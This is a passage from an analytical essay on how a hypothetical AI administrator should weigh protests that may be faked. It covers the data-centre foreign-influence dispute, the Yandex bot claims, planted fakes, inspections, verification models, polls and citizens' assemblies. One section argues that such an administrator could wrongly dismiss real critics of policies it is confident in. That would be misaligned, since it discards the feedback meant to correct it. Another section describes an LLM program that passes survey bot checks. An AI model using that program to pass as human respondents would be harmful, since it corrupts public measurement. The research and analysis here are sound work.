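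The administrator could make credentials optional and treat the number of verified signatures, less some allowance for borrowed credentials, as the minimum number of objectors. If 3,000 residents sign with credentials and another 5,000 people sign without them, there are probably close to 3,000 objectors or more. The administrator would still have to decide how much weight to give the other 5,000 signatures. If it ignored them, people without documents and people afraid to enrol would be no better off than if credentials were compulsory.

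## What happens when real protest is dismissed as fake?

An administrator that ignored the 5,000 unverified signatures would also ignore some real objectors. Human leaders have dismissed real protesters more openly. Donald Trump claimed that people protesting against Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court were paid to be there. Viktor Orbán, as prime minister of Hungary, often attributed left-wing protests to funding from the financier George Soros. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Turkey's leader, called the Gezi Park protesters of 2013 *çapulcu*, which roughly means looters with nothing else to do.

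Ekmekci and Lauermann, who collected these examples, think the leader in each one is arguing that the protesters' motives have nothing to do with what they know about the policy, so the size of the crowd is not evidence about the policy. Erdoğan does this with an insult, without alleging that the protesters were paid or controlled from abroad.

### A false claim can do the work of a fake

Suppose nobody fakes protests in the worked example, but the administrator comes to believe that a group fakes a protest in half of the quiet cases. It would then trust each real protest too little to concede. It would avoid eight mistaken concessions but keep 16 harmful policies that it would otherwise have dropped. The rumour would harm the protesters as much as the group itself would have.

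The administrator could discover this mistake by counting protests. A group that active would have produced protests against about 62 of the 100 policies, but only 24 drew protests. A claim about a single protest is harder to test, because there is no long record to compare it with.

When people know that convincing fakes exist, liars can benefit by dismissing true evidence as fake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for this benefit. Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the idea in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, reported in *The Liar's Dividend* (2025). Participants read or watched reports of real political scandals, followed by invented responses from the politicians. Falsely calling the story misinformation won back more support than apologising or staying silent. This tactic worked against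 written reports but largely failed against video.

These experiments were about scandals, so applying them to protest is an inference. Video might protect protesters from the claim that nobody came, but film of a crowd can't show whether the marchers were paid. A liar is therefore probably safer making false claims about protesters' motives than about their numbers.

Correctly exposing a fake group can also harm honest ones. In *Poisoning the Well* (2023), Edward Walker and Andrew Le found experimentally that when people learned an advocacy group was a front for a company, they trusted other advocacy groups less. An administrator that publicised every fake campaign it caught might reduce public support for real ones.

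### The dispute over American data centres

The AI industry needs data centres, large buildings full of computers that use a lot of electricity, but many Americans don't want one nearby. In a University of Pennsylvania survey in early August 2026, 61% opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 percentage points since February and March, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). Opponents complain of higher electricity bills, water shortages, noise and pollution, and officials of both parties have backed moratoriums.

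Some supporters of the data centre industry attributed the opposition to foreign money. In May, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said, "It's not organic and local." Kevin O'Leary, an investor who planned a 40,000-acre data centre in Utah, blamed the Chinese Communist Party for local resistance. Gizmodo's *Republicans Claim Anti-Data Center Movement Is a Chinese Psy-Op* (2026) reports that he then agreed to shrink the project by 75%, partly meeting the demands of local activists and the state's governor.

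On 4 June, Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, led a letter asking the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing on foreign influence campaigns. He spoke of a "disinformation campaign that seeks to block critical infrastructure investments". The letter relied on reports from the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank, and Power The Future, a group that campaigns against environmentalists. Portuondo (2026, *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition*) found that the two reports described funding relationships, similar messages and shared ideology, but did not establish direct coordination between foreign governments and particular American campaigns.

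Food & Water Watch, which campaigns for moratoriums, called the letter's claims "disingenuous attacks" tied to large technology companies, and said that opposition came from rising bills, scarce water and pollution. Trump, asked the same day whether he worried that China was funding the movement, said he did not. Six days later, Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate, according to his office's *Cotton to DOJ* (2026). Guthrie himself was under pressure over data centres in his own district, according to E&E News' *Powerful House Republican getting pressure on data centers back home*.

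There was a foreign campaign, but it was weak. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), a threat report from June, describes how the company banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that probably belonged to staff at a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments. The operators wrote their prompts in Chinese and asked for English comments and cartoons about data centres raising household bills. Fake American accounts then posted these on X beside links to legitimate news stories. The operators also asked ChatGPT to edit work reports in which they discussed building believable personas and keeping backup accounts.

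OpenAI found little or no engagement with most of the posts. It put the activity in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which ranks influence operations by how far they spread. The company said the operators had tried to exploit existing concerns.

On 27 August, X published its own finding, a "bot farm" of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. Of these, 200, or one in a thousand, had posted in a way that "could manipulate a legitimate debate about American AI and energy policy". The account names included Thomas Jackson and Patricia Robinson (Tom's Hardware, *X busts 200,000-strong Chinese bot farm*). Some illustrations matched those in OpenAI's report, so the two companies had probably found parts of the same operation (Engadget, *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm posting anti-AI data center*, 2026).

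Both companies depend on data centres, and X's owner, Elon Musk, also runs an AI business. That gave them a reason to play up the foreign role, which makes it more significant that both called the underlying debate legitimate.

### From 200 accounts to a national movement

Other people drew larger conclusions. Jared Moskowitz, a Democratic congressman, said that foreign "psyop operations" were successfully dividing Americans. Shaun Maguire, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia, said that the hostility to data centres had "started with China". The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative outlet, reported both reactions in *Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive* (2026). It also suggested that the 200 accounts might belong to a larger operation on several platforms, which nobody has ruled out. But in the same report, the Bitcoin Policy Institute's head of research, who thinks China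 magnified the anger, described the movement as otherwise "organic".

OECD's *Chinese AI-Driven Bot Farm Manipulates US AI Policy Debate on X* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, exaggerated the finding in a different way by describing the posts as "misinformation". X hadn't called their claims false. Electricity prices were rising, though developers dispute how much data centres contributed. An administrator that read the entry instead of X's statement would misunderstand what the accounts had done.

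DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* lists what X left out, including how many people saw the posts, what the other 199,800 accounts were doing, and whether the 200 formed a dedicated campaign. Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University, reconstructed some of the activity and found that it had essentially no audience. DiResta writes that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact". She cites six networks linked to China and Iran that targeted the 2022 American midterms. They produced 705,864 tweets, 84% of which got no likes.

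Foreign operators often target existing disputes. Graphika's *The #Americans*, published on 30 October 2026, identified three sets of accounts linked to Spamouflage, a Chinese state-linked operation, that posed as American voters before the midterms. Two years earlier, Graphika's chief intelligence officer, Jack Stubbs, had said that such accounts targeted "organic but hyper-sensitive social rifts" (quoted in Graphika, 2024). According to OpenAI, the same operation attacked an Australian mining company in 2022 over its planned rare-earths plant in Texas. If foreign operators target disputes that people already care about, finding their fake accounts shows that a dispute is heated but gives very little evidence of who started it.

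The survey results don't depend on how many accounts posted on X. The fake accounts could have affected the results only by persuading people, and accounts without an audience can't have persuaded many. An administrator could therefore have deleted all 200 accounts, and its estimate of the opposition would have stayed almost the same.

### The bots that Ukraine did not silence

In October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian search company. Within days, people said the strikes had silenced Russian accounts that posed as supporters of Trump, the British party Reform UK and Alternative for Germany (AfD). President Volodymyr Zelensky told the Warsaw Security Forum that there was less hate online "because there were fewer bots". The Kyiv Independent's *No, Ukraine's strikes on Yandex data centers didn't cripple Russian influence ops* reports that a Polish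 minister cited information from his country's security service about a "radical decline", but that nobody has published such data.

The story rested partly on a confusion over the word "bot". A chart from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, showed bot traffic from Yandex's network falling almost to zero. Those bots were mainly crawlers, as Cybernews' *Yandex bot traffic fell, but the troll farm story does not hold* explains. Crawlers fetch web pages for a search engine and don't post on social media.

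Several groups checked whether activity had fallen. Valdemar Osted, of the Scandinavian firm Common Consultancy, compared Facebook posts from 76 AfD politicians and 136 pro-Trump accounts with each account's normal activity. In the results Mother Jones quotes, the AfD figures ranged from 8% below normal to 5% above, and the pro-Trump figures from 4% to 10% above. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* also found no notable decline. Cloudflare's own later analysis, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Malicious Russian disinformation bot traffic barely flinches*, covers only traffic that passes through its services. Within that traffic, Russian visits to social media fell by 0.6%, and automated posts, replies and likes from Russia on one platform fell by 5.7%.

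At least one of the apparent collapses came from real people's posting habits. Some users pointed to a sudden drop in posts containing "Free Palestine". The Israeli newspaper Globes reports that FakeReporter, a group that investigates online manipulation, found that these posts rose sharply on 7 October, the third anniversary of the start of the war, and that the rise was mostly organic and faded the next day.

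The reasoning behind the rumour wasn't absurd. The Forward's *When Iran's internet went down during its war with Israel* reports that a network of fake accounts posting about British politics fell silent for 16 days after Israeli strikes on Iran in June 2025, according to Cyabra, a company that sells disinformation detection. But Cyabra had identified the accounts beforehand and watched the same ones stop, whereas in the Yandex case people saw an overall count fall, or thought they did, and inferred that the missing posts were fake.

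One widely shared graph showed activity around AfD falling by 56%. An administrator that took 56% as the share of fakes would have counted 10,000 real supporters as 4,400. People are prone to such mistakes. Mother Jones cites a 2023 study by media scholars at Indiana University in which participants tended to overestimate how common bots were. The researchers noted that someone may dismiss an opponent's account by calling it a bot. DiResta told the magazine that the Yandex story supported "the comforting belief that your political enemies aren't even real".

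### Planting fakes to discredit a protest

In the data-centre dispute, the operators seem to have wanted to strengthen the opposition, but they accidentally gave its critics an argument. An opponent of a protest could do this deliberately. Suppose 10,000 real people are protesting online, and the administrator discards any online protest once detectors flag more than 20% of its accounts. If the detectors make no mistakes, the opponent needs to add only 2,501 fake accounts, because 2,501 out of 12,501 is just over 20%. The broadband industry paid about 50 cents for each fake comment to the FCC. At that price, getting the protest discarded would cost about $1,250.

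The saboteur wants the detector to find these fakes, so they can be crude. She could use accounts created that morning, with identical slogans and no followers. Detectors also flag some real people, which makes her job easier. With a 5% error rate, the detector already flags 500 of the real protesters, so 1,876 obvious fakes are enough.

A higher cut-off only increases the number of fakes the saboteur needs. At 50%, she needs 10,001, which an organised interest could still easily produce. At 10%, which might look like a strict defence against manipulation, she needs 1,112.

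She might not even have to join the protest. The Chinese accounts on X shared an article about data centres from the Southern Maryland Chronicle, a local news site. Its publisher, David Higgins II, told the Washington Free Beacon that he had no relationship with the accounts and could not control who shared his work. If the administrator counted support from fake accounts against a cause, anyone could discredit a newspaper or a residents' group by praising it from fake accounts.

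### Removing accounts or discounting the cause

The administrator could instead remove the flagged accounts and count the rest, or estimate the number of fakes and subtract it. The table compares these rules for a detector that correctly classifies 95% of real accounts and 95% of fake ones. In the first row, opponents plant fakes in a real protest, and in the second, organisers add fakes to a small one.

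| Protest | Real objectors | Discard if over 20% flagged | Remove flagged accounts | Subtract estimated fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real people and 2,501 planted fakes | 10,000 | 0 | 9,625 | 10,000 |
| 500 real people and 9,500 fakes from the organisers | 500 | 0 | 950 | 500 |

Discarding the protest loses every real objector in both cases. Removal comes close to the right total in the first case, although it throws out 500 real people and keeps 125 fakes. In the second, it leaves 475 of each, so the protest looks almost twice its real size. Subtraction gives the right totals, but it would be slightly off if the planted fakes were easier to catch than usual. For example, if the detector caught all 2,501 of them in the first protest, the administrator would count 9,861 real people.

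The administrator could use subtraction for the count and still read messages from flagged accounts, since a claim can be true whoever posted it.

Virtual votes also leave a saboteur little to gain from planting fake supporters, because they cancel those supporters if the administrator estimates the fakes correctly. Under that rule, she would do better to have her fakes defend the policy openly.

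Penalising whoever made or bought the fakes, on either side, makes more sense than discarding a padded protest. Discarding it would deter organisers more than just removing or subtracting the fakes, which loses them only what they paid. But it would also let their opponents use the tactic described above, and most of the people punished would have done nothing wrong. New York's attorney general took roughly the first approach when three lead generators paid to settle over the FCC comments, while real people's comments stayed in the docket.

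That requires finding out who was responsible, which is harder than finding the fakes. DiResta explains that a platform's technical data, such as login patterns and internet addresses, may show that a network operates from China but not who runs it or whether the government directs it. If nobody can identify the culprit, the administrator has no good grounds for penalising either side.

### Why the administrator is a bad judge of its own critics

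If the administrator rules that a protest is fake, it doesn't have to change its policy. This gives a human government a temptation to dismiss real protest. An AI system might be biased in the same way even if it has no wish to protect itself, because its judgment of whether a protest is fake depends partly on how good it believes the policy is.

In the worked example, suppose a group does stage protests in half of the quiet cases. If the administrator thinks that a policy has a 50% chance of doing serious harm and then sees a protest, the probability that the protest is staged is about 38%. For the same protest, the probability is 61% with the 20% chance of harm used earlier, and 76% if the administrator is confident in the policy and gives it only a 5% chance of doing harm.

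An administrator that is confident in a policy may infer that protest against it is fake. This reasoning is correct if the confidence is justified. If it isn't, the administrator rejects the evidence that would have corrected its mistake. The people most likely to be called fake are those protesting against the mistaken policies it is most confident in. A separate body that judged the protesters' authenticity without considering the merits of the policy would not have this problem.

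### An independent body

Social media companies once had a version of such a body in the Stanford Internet Observatory, where DiResta worked. It published more than 70 analyses of influence operations and platform takedowns between 2019 and 2024. The platforms decided which accounts to remove and often gave the researchers the data. The researchers examined who the accounts had impersonated, how they coordinated and whether anybody paid attention. Their evidence supported some of the platforms' descriptions of networks but not others.

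The arrangement worked because platforms had technical data that outsiders lacked, and outsiders could follow a campaign from one platform to another, which a single platform couldn't. An authenticity body for the administrator would need both kinds of access. It would also learn who organises with whom, so it should keep the raw data away from the administrator and pass on only totals and reasons.

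Independence is hard to keep. DiResta says political pressure closed the Stanford observatory after critics portrayed its work as censorship. She has a personal stake in that account, but such bodies are clearly vulnerable to political pressure. A body that depended on the administrator for money or appointments would be only as independent as the administrator allowed. A legislature or a court could appoint its members instead, ideally with a budget fixed for several years, but whoever chose them would then have some influence over which protests counted.

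### Appeals and published error rates

With a 5% error rate, 500 of the 10,000 real protesters would need a way to be counted again. Individual appeals would be a poor way to correct the count, though they might suit people whose accounts the administrator had suspended. Few protesters would go to the trouble, and the decision might come before their appeals were resolved. The administrator also couldn't treat a failure to appeal as an admission, just as the South Coast air district couldn't treat silence as one. It would be more practical to let an organiser or a group of residents challenge the finding about the whole protest and give names only to the independent body.

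The body should publish how often it makes each kind of mistake. It should report these rates separately for new accounts, short messages and minority languages, because an overall figure would hide which people suffer most from errors. It could measure the rates by adding volunteers' real accounts and purpose-made fakes to the material its detectors examine. Publishing the results would help manipulators somewhat by showing them which disguises worked, but much less than publishing the detector itself would.

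A second record would help with the liar's dividend. If the body listed every time an official called a protest fake, along with what it later found, officials who did so without evidence would build up a public history of being wrong. At present, a politician who says a crowd was paid seldom has to revisit the claim.

### Who has to prove it?

Whoever calls a protest fake, including the administrator, should have to prove it. Evidence could support that accusation, but protesters can't prove that nobody paid them or that no foreign account repeated their slogans.

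How much an accuser has to prove should depend on what the accusation would lead to. Failing a reasonable test might be enough to remove a few accounts from the count, if somebody could challenge the result. To discount a whole protest, the accuser should have to show roughly how many participants were fake and that too few real ones remained to matter. Showing that some were fake should never be enough. By this standard, X's 200 accounts could have been removed from the count. The reports that the House Republicans cited showed shared messages and funding, which would not have justified removing anybody.

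The same applies to general suspicion of a certain kind of protest. In the worked example, the administrator should stop conceding only if staged protests occur in more than about 12% of the cases that would otherwise be quiet. If an accuser proved that protests were staged in one in fifty of those cases, the administrator should still concede when a protest occurs.

Putting a strict burden of proof on the accuser protects liveness but reduces safety somewhat. Only three of the supposed senders of the South Coast emails disowned theirs, so under this standard nearly all of the emails would count as real opposition to rules meant to save lives, even if most were fake.

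The administrator could limit that harm by reporting three numbers instead of one: how many participants were confirmed, how many were shown to be fake, and how many nobody could verify. For the emails, the third number would have been enormous, and the board would have known how little it could learn from its inbox. A burden of proof that protects unverified people from being dismissed as fake doesn't require the administrator to treat them as confirmed or to give them what they ask for.

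## What could the administrator do instead of counting protesters?

Even with those three numbers, the South Coast board would not have known whether the furnace rules would hurt anybody. The administrator could instead treat a protest as a reason to investigate the complaint, and concede only if the complaint turned out to be true. If residents say that a quarry has polluted their well, a water test gives the same result no matter how many people complained or how many of them are real.

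### Protest as a fire alarm

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, compared two ways for the US Congress to supervise federal agencies. It can send out "police patrols", which look for misconduct whether or not anyone has complained, or wait for "fire alarms", which are complaints from people and groups the agency has affected. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, explain that alarms are attractive because the people who complain do the work of finding out what went wrong, and because an agency that expects complaints may behave better.

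The administrator needs less evidence to treat a protest as an alarm than to grant a concession. In the first worked example, the 29% chance of harm was too low to justify a concession, but it is easily high enough to justify sending an inspector.

People who sound alarms are rarely neutral. Cameron and Gordon describe Canice Prendergast's model of agencies that hand out benefits, in which clients complain when an official refuses them but not when one pays them by mistake. An administrator that relied on alarms alone would find people it had wrongly refused and miss people it had wrongly paid. Alarms can also come too often. A judge who dissents from her colleagues can alert the US Supreme Court to a doubtful ruling, but if her views are extreme she may dissent so often that the Court stops paying attention.

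Cameron and Gordon's analysis concerns election challengers who accuse the politician in office. Voters can learn a great deal from these accusations, but only if they can check the evidence with almost no effort or expense. Otherwise the politician can call the accusation fake, and voters will often disregard it. A government can check evidence more easily than a voter can, because it can afford to send somebody to look.

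*Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* (Bawn 1994) gives three possible reasons to believe an alarm: the sender may have given something up to raise it, may face a penalty for lying, or may want the same thing as the listener. An organised group has a reputation to lose because it expects to deal with the government again. Unorganised people don't, and they must first make an effort to find out what a policy does. Inspection therefore helps unorganised people most, because they have little else to make them credible.

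Bawn also points out that Congress usually knows what the Sierra Club or the National Coal Association wants from air-quality rules, but is less certain about what the current rules achieve. The administrator would often be in the same position with a familiar lobby, so it could learn something new from an inspection but not from another protest.

### When staging stops paying

Suppose a concession is worth 1,000,000 to a group and a convincing staged protest costs 50,000. Under one rule, the administrator concedes to any convincing protest. Under the other, it responds to the protest by sending inspectors, and concedes only if they uphold the complaint. They uphold 95% of true complaints and mistakenly uphold 4% of false ones. The table shows what a group can expect to gain after paying for its protest, assuming a real protest costs as much as a staged one.

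| | Protest wins the concession | Protest triggers an inspection |
|---|---|---|
| False grievance | 950,000 | 40,000 − 50,000 = −10,000 |
| True grievance | 950,000 | 950,000 − 50,000 = 900,000 |

Staging a protest is no longer profitable, while a true grievance still nearly always succeeds, but the margin is thin. Staging is profitable whenever the value of the concession, multiplied by the chance that inspectors uphold a false complaint, exceeds the cost of the protest. Here, that means upholding more than 5% of false complaints. If an online campaign could trigger an inspection for 10,000, the threshold would fall to 1%. It therefore still helps if triggering an inspection costs something, even though the crowd no longer decides the outcome.

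Inspections would also undo much of the damage in the first worked example. If the administrator inspected all 62 protests, real and staged, it would concede about 19 times, and about 17 of those concessions would be over harmful policies. Without inspections, it would never concede. Even before the group appeared, it conceded wrongly eight times.

If staging stopped, the inspections might look like a waste of money. The administrator would have to commit to them anyway, since fake protests would return without them. It would still learn something from each visit, because a third of the honest protests in that example were against harmless policies.

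### Which complaints deserve a check

*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) analyses a contract between two people when only one of them can see what happened and the other must pay to find out. In the best contract with a fixed rule for checking, they verify large losses but not small ones. This is one explanation for why insurance policies have a deductible, the part of a loss that the customer bears. An administrator could likewise settle minor complaints by a standard rule and save its inspectors for serious ones.

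Townsend also showed that checking at random can leave both sides better off than a fixed rule. But in the worked example, an administrator that conceded to every protest it didn't check would have to inspect about 99% of protests to make staging unprofitable. If it inspected only half, it would also need to fine exposed fakers about 980,000, nearly the whole value of the concession.

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, considered how to choose among several claimants, such as towns that all want the same new hospital. Each town knows how much use the hospital would get there, but the government can find out only by paying for a study. The best rule names one favoured town in advance and compares the other towns' claims, minus the cost of a study, with a threshold. Suppose a study costs 1 and the threshold is 6. If the other towns claim values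 of 5 and 6, subtracting the cost leaves 4 and 5, which are both below the threshold, so the favoured town gets the hospital without a study. If one of them claims 9 and no town claims more, the government studies that town and builds there only if the claim is true.

The more expensive a town is to check, the more likely it is to be the favoured one. For protest, this suggests giving the benefit of the doubt to people whose hardship is hard to measure, such as those with chronic pain. That could work only if the administrator already knew who belonged to the group, since everyone else would have a reason to claim they did.

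*Costly verification in collective decisions* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2020) has the model closest to protest. In it, a decision-maker chooses between a new policy and the status quo. Each participant can cast a bare vote, which has a standard weight, or make a specific claim about how much is at stake, which is weighted at its stated value minus the cost of checking it. The decision-maker checks a claim only if it is decisive, meaning that a bare vote from that participant would have changed the result.

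Suppose two drivers' associations want lorries to keep using a road, and a residents' association wants to ban them. A bare vote has a weight of 3, and a claim of harm has a weight 1 less than the harm claimed, to allow for the check. If everyone casts a bare vote, the ban loses by 6 to 3. If the residents instead claim a harm of 9, the ban wins by 8 to 6, so the administrator checks the claim and keeps the lorries if it is false. A claim of 5 would lose by 6 to 4 even if it were true, so the administrator would have no reason to check it.

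Exaggeration achieves nothing under this rule, because the administrator checks any false claim that could change the result. A group caught exaggerating loses the decision but faces no other punishment. The standard weight also saves money, because a group with a modest grievance can get a hearing without exaggerating it.

But the model assumes that participants act separately. Suppose two residents' associations each claim a harm of 9. The ban wins by 16 to 6, and it would still win by 11 to 6 if one of them had cast a bare vote instead. Neither claim is decisive alone, so the administrator would check neither, and an organiser who ran both associations could lie in both claims without being caught. An administrator that expected organised campaigns would have to look for combinations of claims that changed the result together. The model also takes the list of participants as given, so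 an invented association would get a weight of 3 without being checked.

Inspectors' mistakes create a further limit. In Erlanson and Kleiner's model, if a check misses 4% of lies, a specific claim can succeed at most 25 times as often as the weakest claim, because a better chance would make lying worthwhile. If bare votes won only 2% of the time, even the most serious true claim could win no more than half the time. True complaints did better in the worked example because staging a protest cost 50,000, while lying is free in the model. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, study people who report their own scores, such as marks on a home exam, and also find the problem much harder when checks are unreliable.

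Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, studied how to choose a winner when many groups compete for one thing and false claims can't be punished severely. They found that the best rule is to shortlist every group whose claim is above a threshold, along with some below it, and then draw the winner at random. If fifty villages applied for one flood barrier, a village that invented the worst damage would gain only a place on the shortlist.

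### Flooding the inspectors

Someone who likes the status quo may want inspections to fail. Suppose the inspectors can handle 100 complaints a year, 100 groups have real ones, and this person adds 900 invented ones. If the inspectors choose at random, a real group's chance of a concession falls from 95% to 9.5%. The inspectors' accuracy doesn't deter her, because she doesn't need any of her complaints to succeed.

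The price of staging marches might deter large-scale fakery. At $50,000 each, 900 staged marches would cost $45 million. But 900 online petitions with a thousand invented names each would cost only $450,000, at the 50 cents a name that the broadband industry paid.

Some floods of complaints are easy to handle, because a million complaints about one well need only one water test. To overwhelm the administrator, the opponent has to invent different grievances in different places, although a language model could easily write these. If the administrator checked the most serious allegations first, the opponent would have a reason to allege deaths. A quick first check would probably help more, since a phone call or a look at a map would show that many of the invented places and people do not exist.

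The administrator could also reserve some inspections for patrols. If inspectors chose 20 of their 100 visits themselves, false alarms couldn't crowd those out. Patrols would also reach people who are too frightened, isolated or busy to complain. Congress does a great deal of oversight without being prompted by complaints.

### Penalties and delay

Fining groups whose complaints fail would make staging and flooding more expensive. In the worked example, if an online campaign costs 10,000, the organizers of a staged one can expect to gain 30,000, and a fine of just over 31,250 would remove the profit. A large group with a true grievance could ignore the fine, since it would have only a 5% chance of paying.

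A fine of 31,250 for complaints that inspectors can't confirm could deter a tenants' group that needs repairs. Suppose the repairs are worth 20,000, a campaign costs 10,000, and the group has only a 60% chance of convincing inspectors because it has no lawyer and few records. Without the fine, the group can expect to gain 2,000. With the fine, it expects to lose 10,500. Even tenants with excellent evidence might not risk owing 31,250 for repairs worth 20,000. The administrator could fine only proven fabrication, such as the use of stolen names, and let complaints that inspectors couldn't confirm fail without punishment.

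Inspection also takes time, during which a harmful policy stays in force. The administrator could suspend the policy as soon as a protest triggered an inspection, but then people would have a reason to fake protests just to get the suspension. If the concession is worth 1,000,000 spread evenly over ten years, a six-month suspension is worth 50,000. With the 4% chance of winning the rest, a staged protest that costs 50,000 would return 88,000 on average. Staging would become profitable once suspensions lasted longer than about five weeks, so suspending policies would be practical only if inspectors could finish within that time.

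When money can repair the harm, the administrator could leave the policy in force and compensate people once the inspectors uphold their complaints. But compensation is no use to someone whose home the government has already demolished. In such cases, a long suspension of the policy may be worthwhile even though it attracts fake protests.

### When there is no fact to inspect

An inspector can measure the noise from a bypass but not whether shorter journeys for drivers justify it. Many protests mix disputes about facts with disputes about values, and some, such as those over abortion or a national flag, are almost entirely about values. The administrator can still survey a random sample to find out how many people hold each opinion.

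Organisers can't flood a random sample because they can't volunteer for it. Suppose a group has 50,000 members in a country of 10 million adults. They could fill the centre of the capital, but they are only 0.5% of the adult population. A random sample of 1,000 adults would include about five of them on average, and between one and ten in about 98% of samples. If five members lied about their opinions, they would move the result by half a percentage point. Adding 50,000 fake accounts would make no difference, as long as the administrator drew its sample from a reliable register of residents.

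A sample also includes people who would never march. Any rule based on turnout is limited because it can't take their opinions into account. The sample's precision depends mainly on how many people answer, so 1,000 answers give a margin of error of about three percentage points whether they come from a town or a large country.

People can still decline to answer, so the sample would be partly self-selected. Suppose the administrator invites 20,000 people, including about 100 members of the organised group, and only 5% of the general public reply. If the organisers persuaded all 100 to reply, the group would provide about 9% of the answers despite receiving only 0.5% of the invitations. If half the public replied, the group's share would be only about 1%. By raising the response rate, repeat visits and payment for people's time would therefore protect the result from manipulation as well as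 make it more accurate.

A small group can barely change the poll's result, but for the same reason the poll can miss a small group that is suffering. If the 50,000 people lived in a valley that a reservoir would flood, the poll would include about five of them, too few to show their views. The administrator could oversample the valley by interviewing another 300 residents, which would bring the margin of error for the valley to about six points. When calculating the national result, it could reduce the weight of the residents' answers to match their true 0.5% share of the population.

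Oversampling needs a list of affected people that doesn't depend on their own claims. Addresses work for a valley, and payment records would work for a benefit cut. If people could simply declare themselves affected, organisers would fill the extra sample with supporters. Even with a reliable list, the administrator might find that 62% of the country approves of the reservoir and 90% of the valley strongly objects, and it would have no statistical method for deciding how much weight to give each result.

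Respondents may also exaggerate if they know that a poll affects policy. *Intervention by Polling Strategic Agents* (Zhang, Parasnis and Amin, 2026) describes a planner that sets prices or subsidies for a network of firms by questioning one randomly chosen firm at a time. The number of questions it needs depends on how the firms differ and how they are connected, but not explicitly on how many there are. The method for keeping answers honest relies on firms not seeing the whole network, so they can't tell whether overstating or understating their preferences would help. This defence probably wouldn't work for most protests, because someone who opposes a bypass knows which way to exaggerate.

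### Survey answers written by machines

Many polls now recruit volunteers online, so fake participants can join them. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that uses a language model to complete online surveys. It gives each invented respondent an age, income, education and home state, and keeps later answers consistent with earlier ones. It also imitates human reading times and mouse movements, and makes typing errors.

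Survey companies use trick questions to catch bots and inattentive people. The program made ten mistakes in 6,000 attempts. One question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the program typed 17 every time. Westwood also set tasks that are easy for a model but hard for most people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly, and the program declined nearly all of them.

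One extra sentence of instructions biased the results. When Westwood told the program to favour Republicans, the Republican share of its votes for president in 2028 rose from 38% to 97%, while the party affiliations it reported barely changed. He then looked at seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, averaging 1,599 respondents each. Adding 10 to 52 fake respondents to a poll would have changed which candidate was ahead, and adding 55 to 97 would have put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error. Those polls were nearly tied, though, and overturning a 60–40 result among 1,600 people would take more than 320 fakes.

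Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that passing trick questions is much easier than staying undetected in a survey panel, where the company can follow each account for months, check its device and look for groups of accounts that behave alike. In their view, Westwood showed only that a program can complete a survey once a human gives it the link, but not that programs can join panels and remain in them without being caught. They also criticise him for withholding his code, which prevents others from testing his results. One of the five researchers works for Prolific, a company that runs such a panel, and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply, so they released it themselves.

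Westwood's results make it unsafe to assume that a coherent answer came from a person, but nobody has shown that fakes can change a well-run panel's results at scale. An administrator should probably be more cautious than a market researcher, because its polls would determine policy and attract better-funded fakers than the people who now cheat on surveys for small payments.

Westwood expects samples drawn from random telephone numbers or addresses to be immune to this attack. The most thorough version is the in-person interview, in which the administrator picks addresses at random and sends an interviewer to speak to a resident at each one. A program can't answer the door, and an organiser trying to influence the result has to find the chosen people among millions. A letter inviting the household to answer online gives weaker protection, because a resident could have a chatbot answer for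 her, though this would affect only one response.

People sampled in person can still give dishonest answers, because neighbours may have coached them and some will tell a government's interviewer whatever seems safest. Interviewers sometimes invent answers to avoid a visit, so supervisors need to call some households back. People with no fixed address are missing from the sample.

An AI administrator might prefer to save this expense by simulating the public. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared answers from people simulated by 28 language models with real answers to 52 attitude questions in the 2024 General Social Survey, an American study. The simulated people's opinions were not related to one another in the way real people's are.

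### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly selects its members at random, as a poll does, but they meet for days or months, hear evidence from several sides and then vote on recommendations. Poll respondents may have thought about the question for only thirty seconds. Ireland held an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair before the 2018 referendum that removed its constitutional ban on most abortions. Assemblies suit disputes about values because members must explain their views to people who disagree with them, and because repeating a slogan online gives it no extra weight in the room.

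Assemblies are small, so they often miss small groups. An assembly of 99 people has a 61% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 0.5% of the population. The valley's residents could appear as witnesses or have a few reserved seats, though reserved seats need the same kind of reliable list as oversampling. Usually only a small share of the people invited agree to give up so much time, so an organised group could again gain by urging its members to accept.

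Members who meet for months are also easier to lobby or bribe than poll respondents whom an interviewer meets once. The largest danger comes from the assembly's organiser, who chooses the question and the experts. If the administrator were the organiser, it could get the recommendation it wanted even if every member were real and honest.

### Votes that become more expensive

Polls and assemblies usually give each person an equal say, however much is at stake for them. Under quadratic voting, everyone gets the same budget of credits, say 100, to spend on several decisions. Casting *n* votes on one decision costs *n*² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. Each extra vote costs two credits more than the last, so someone who cares three times as much about a decision should buy roughly three times as many votes.

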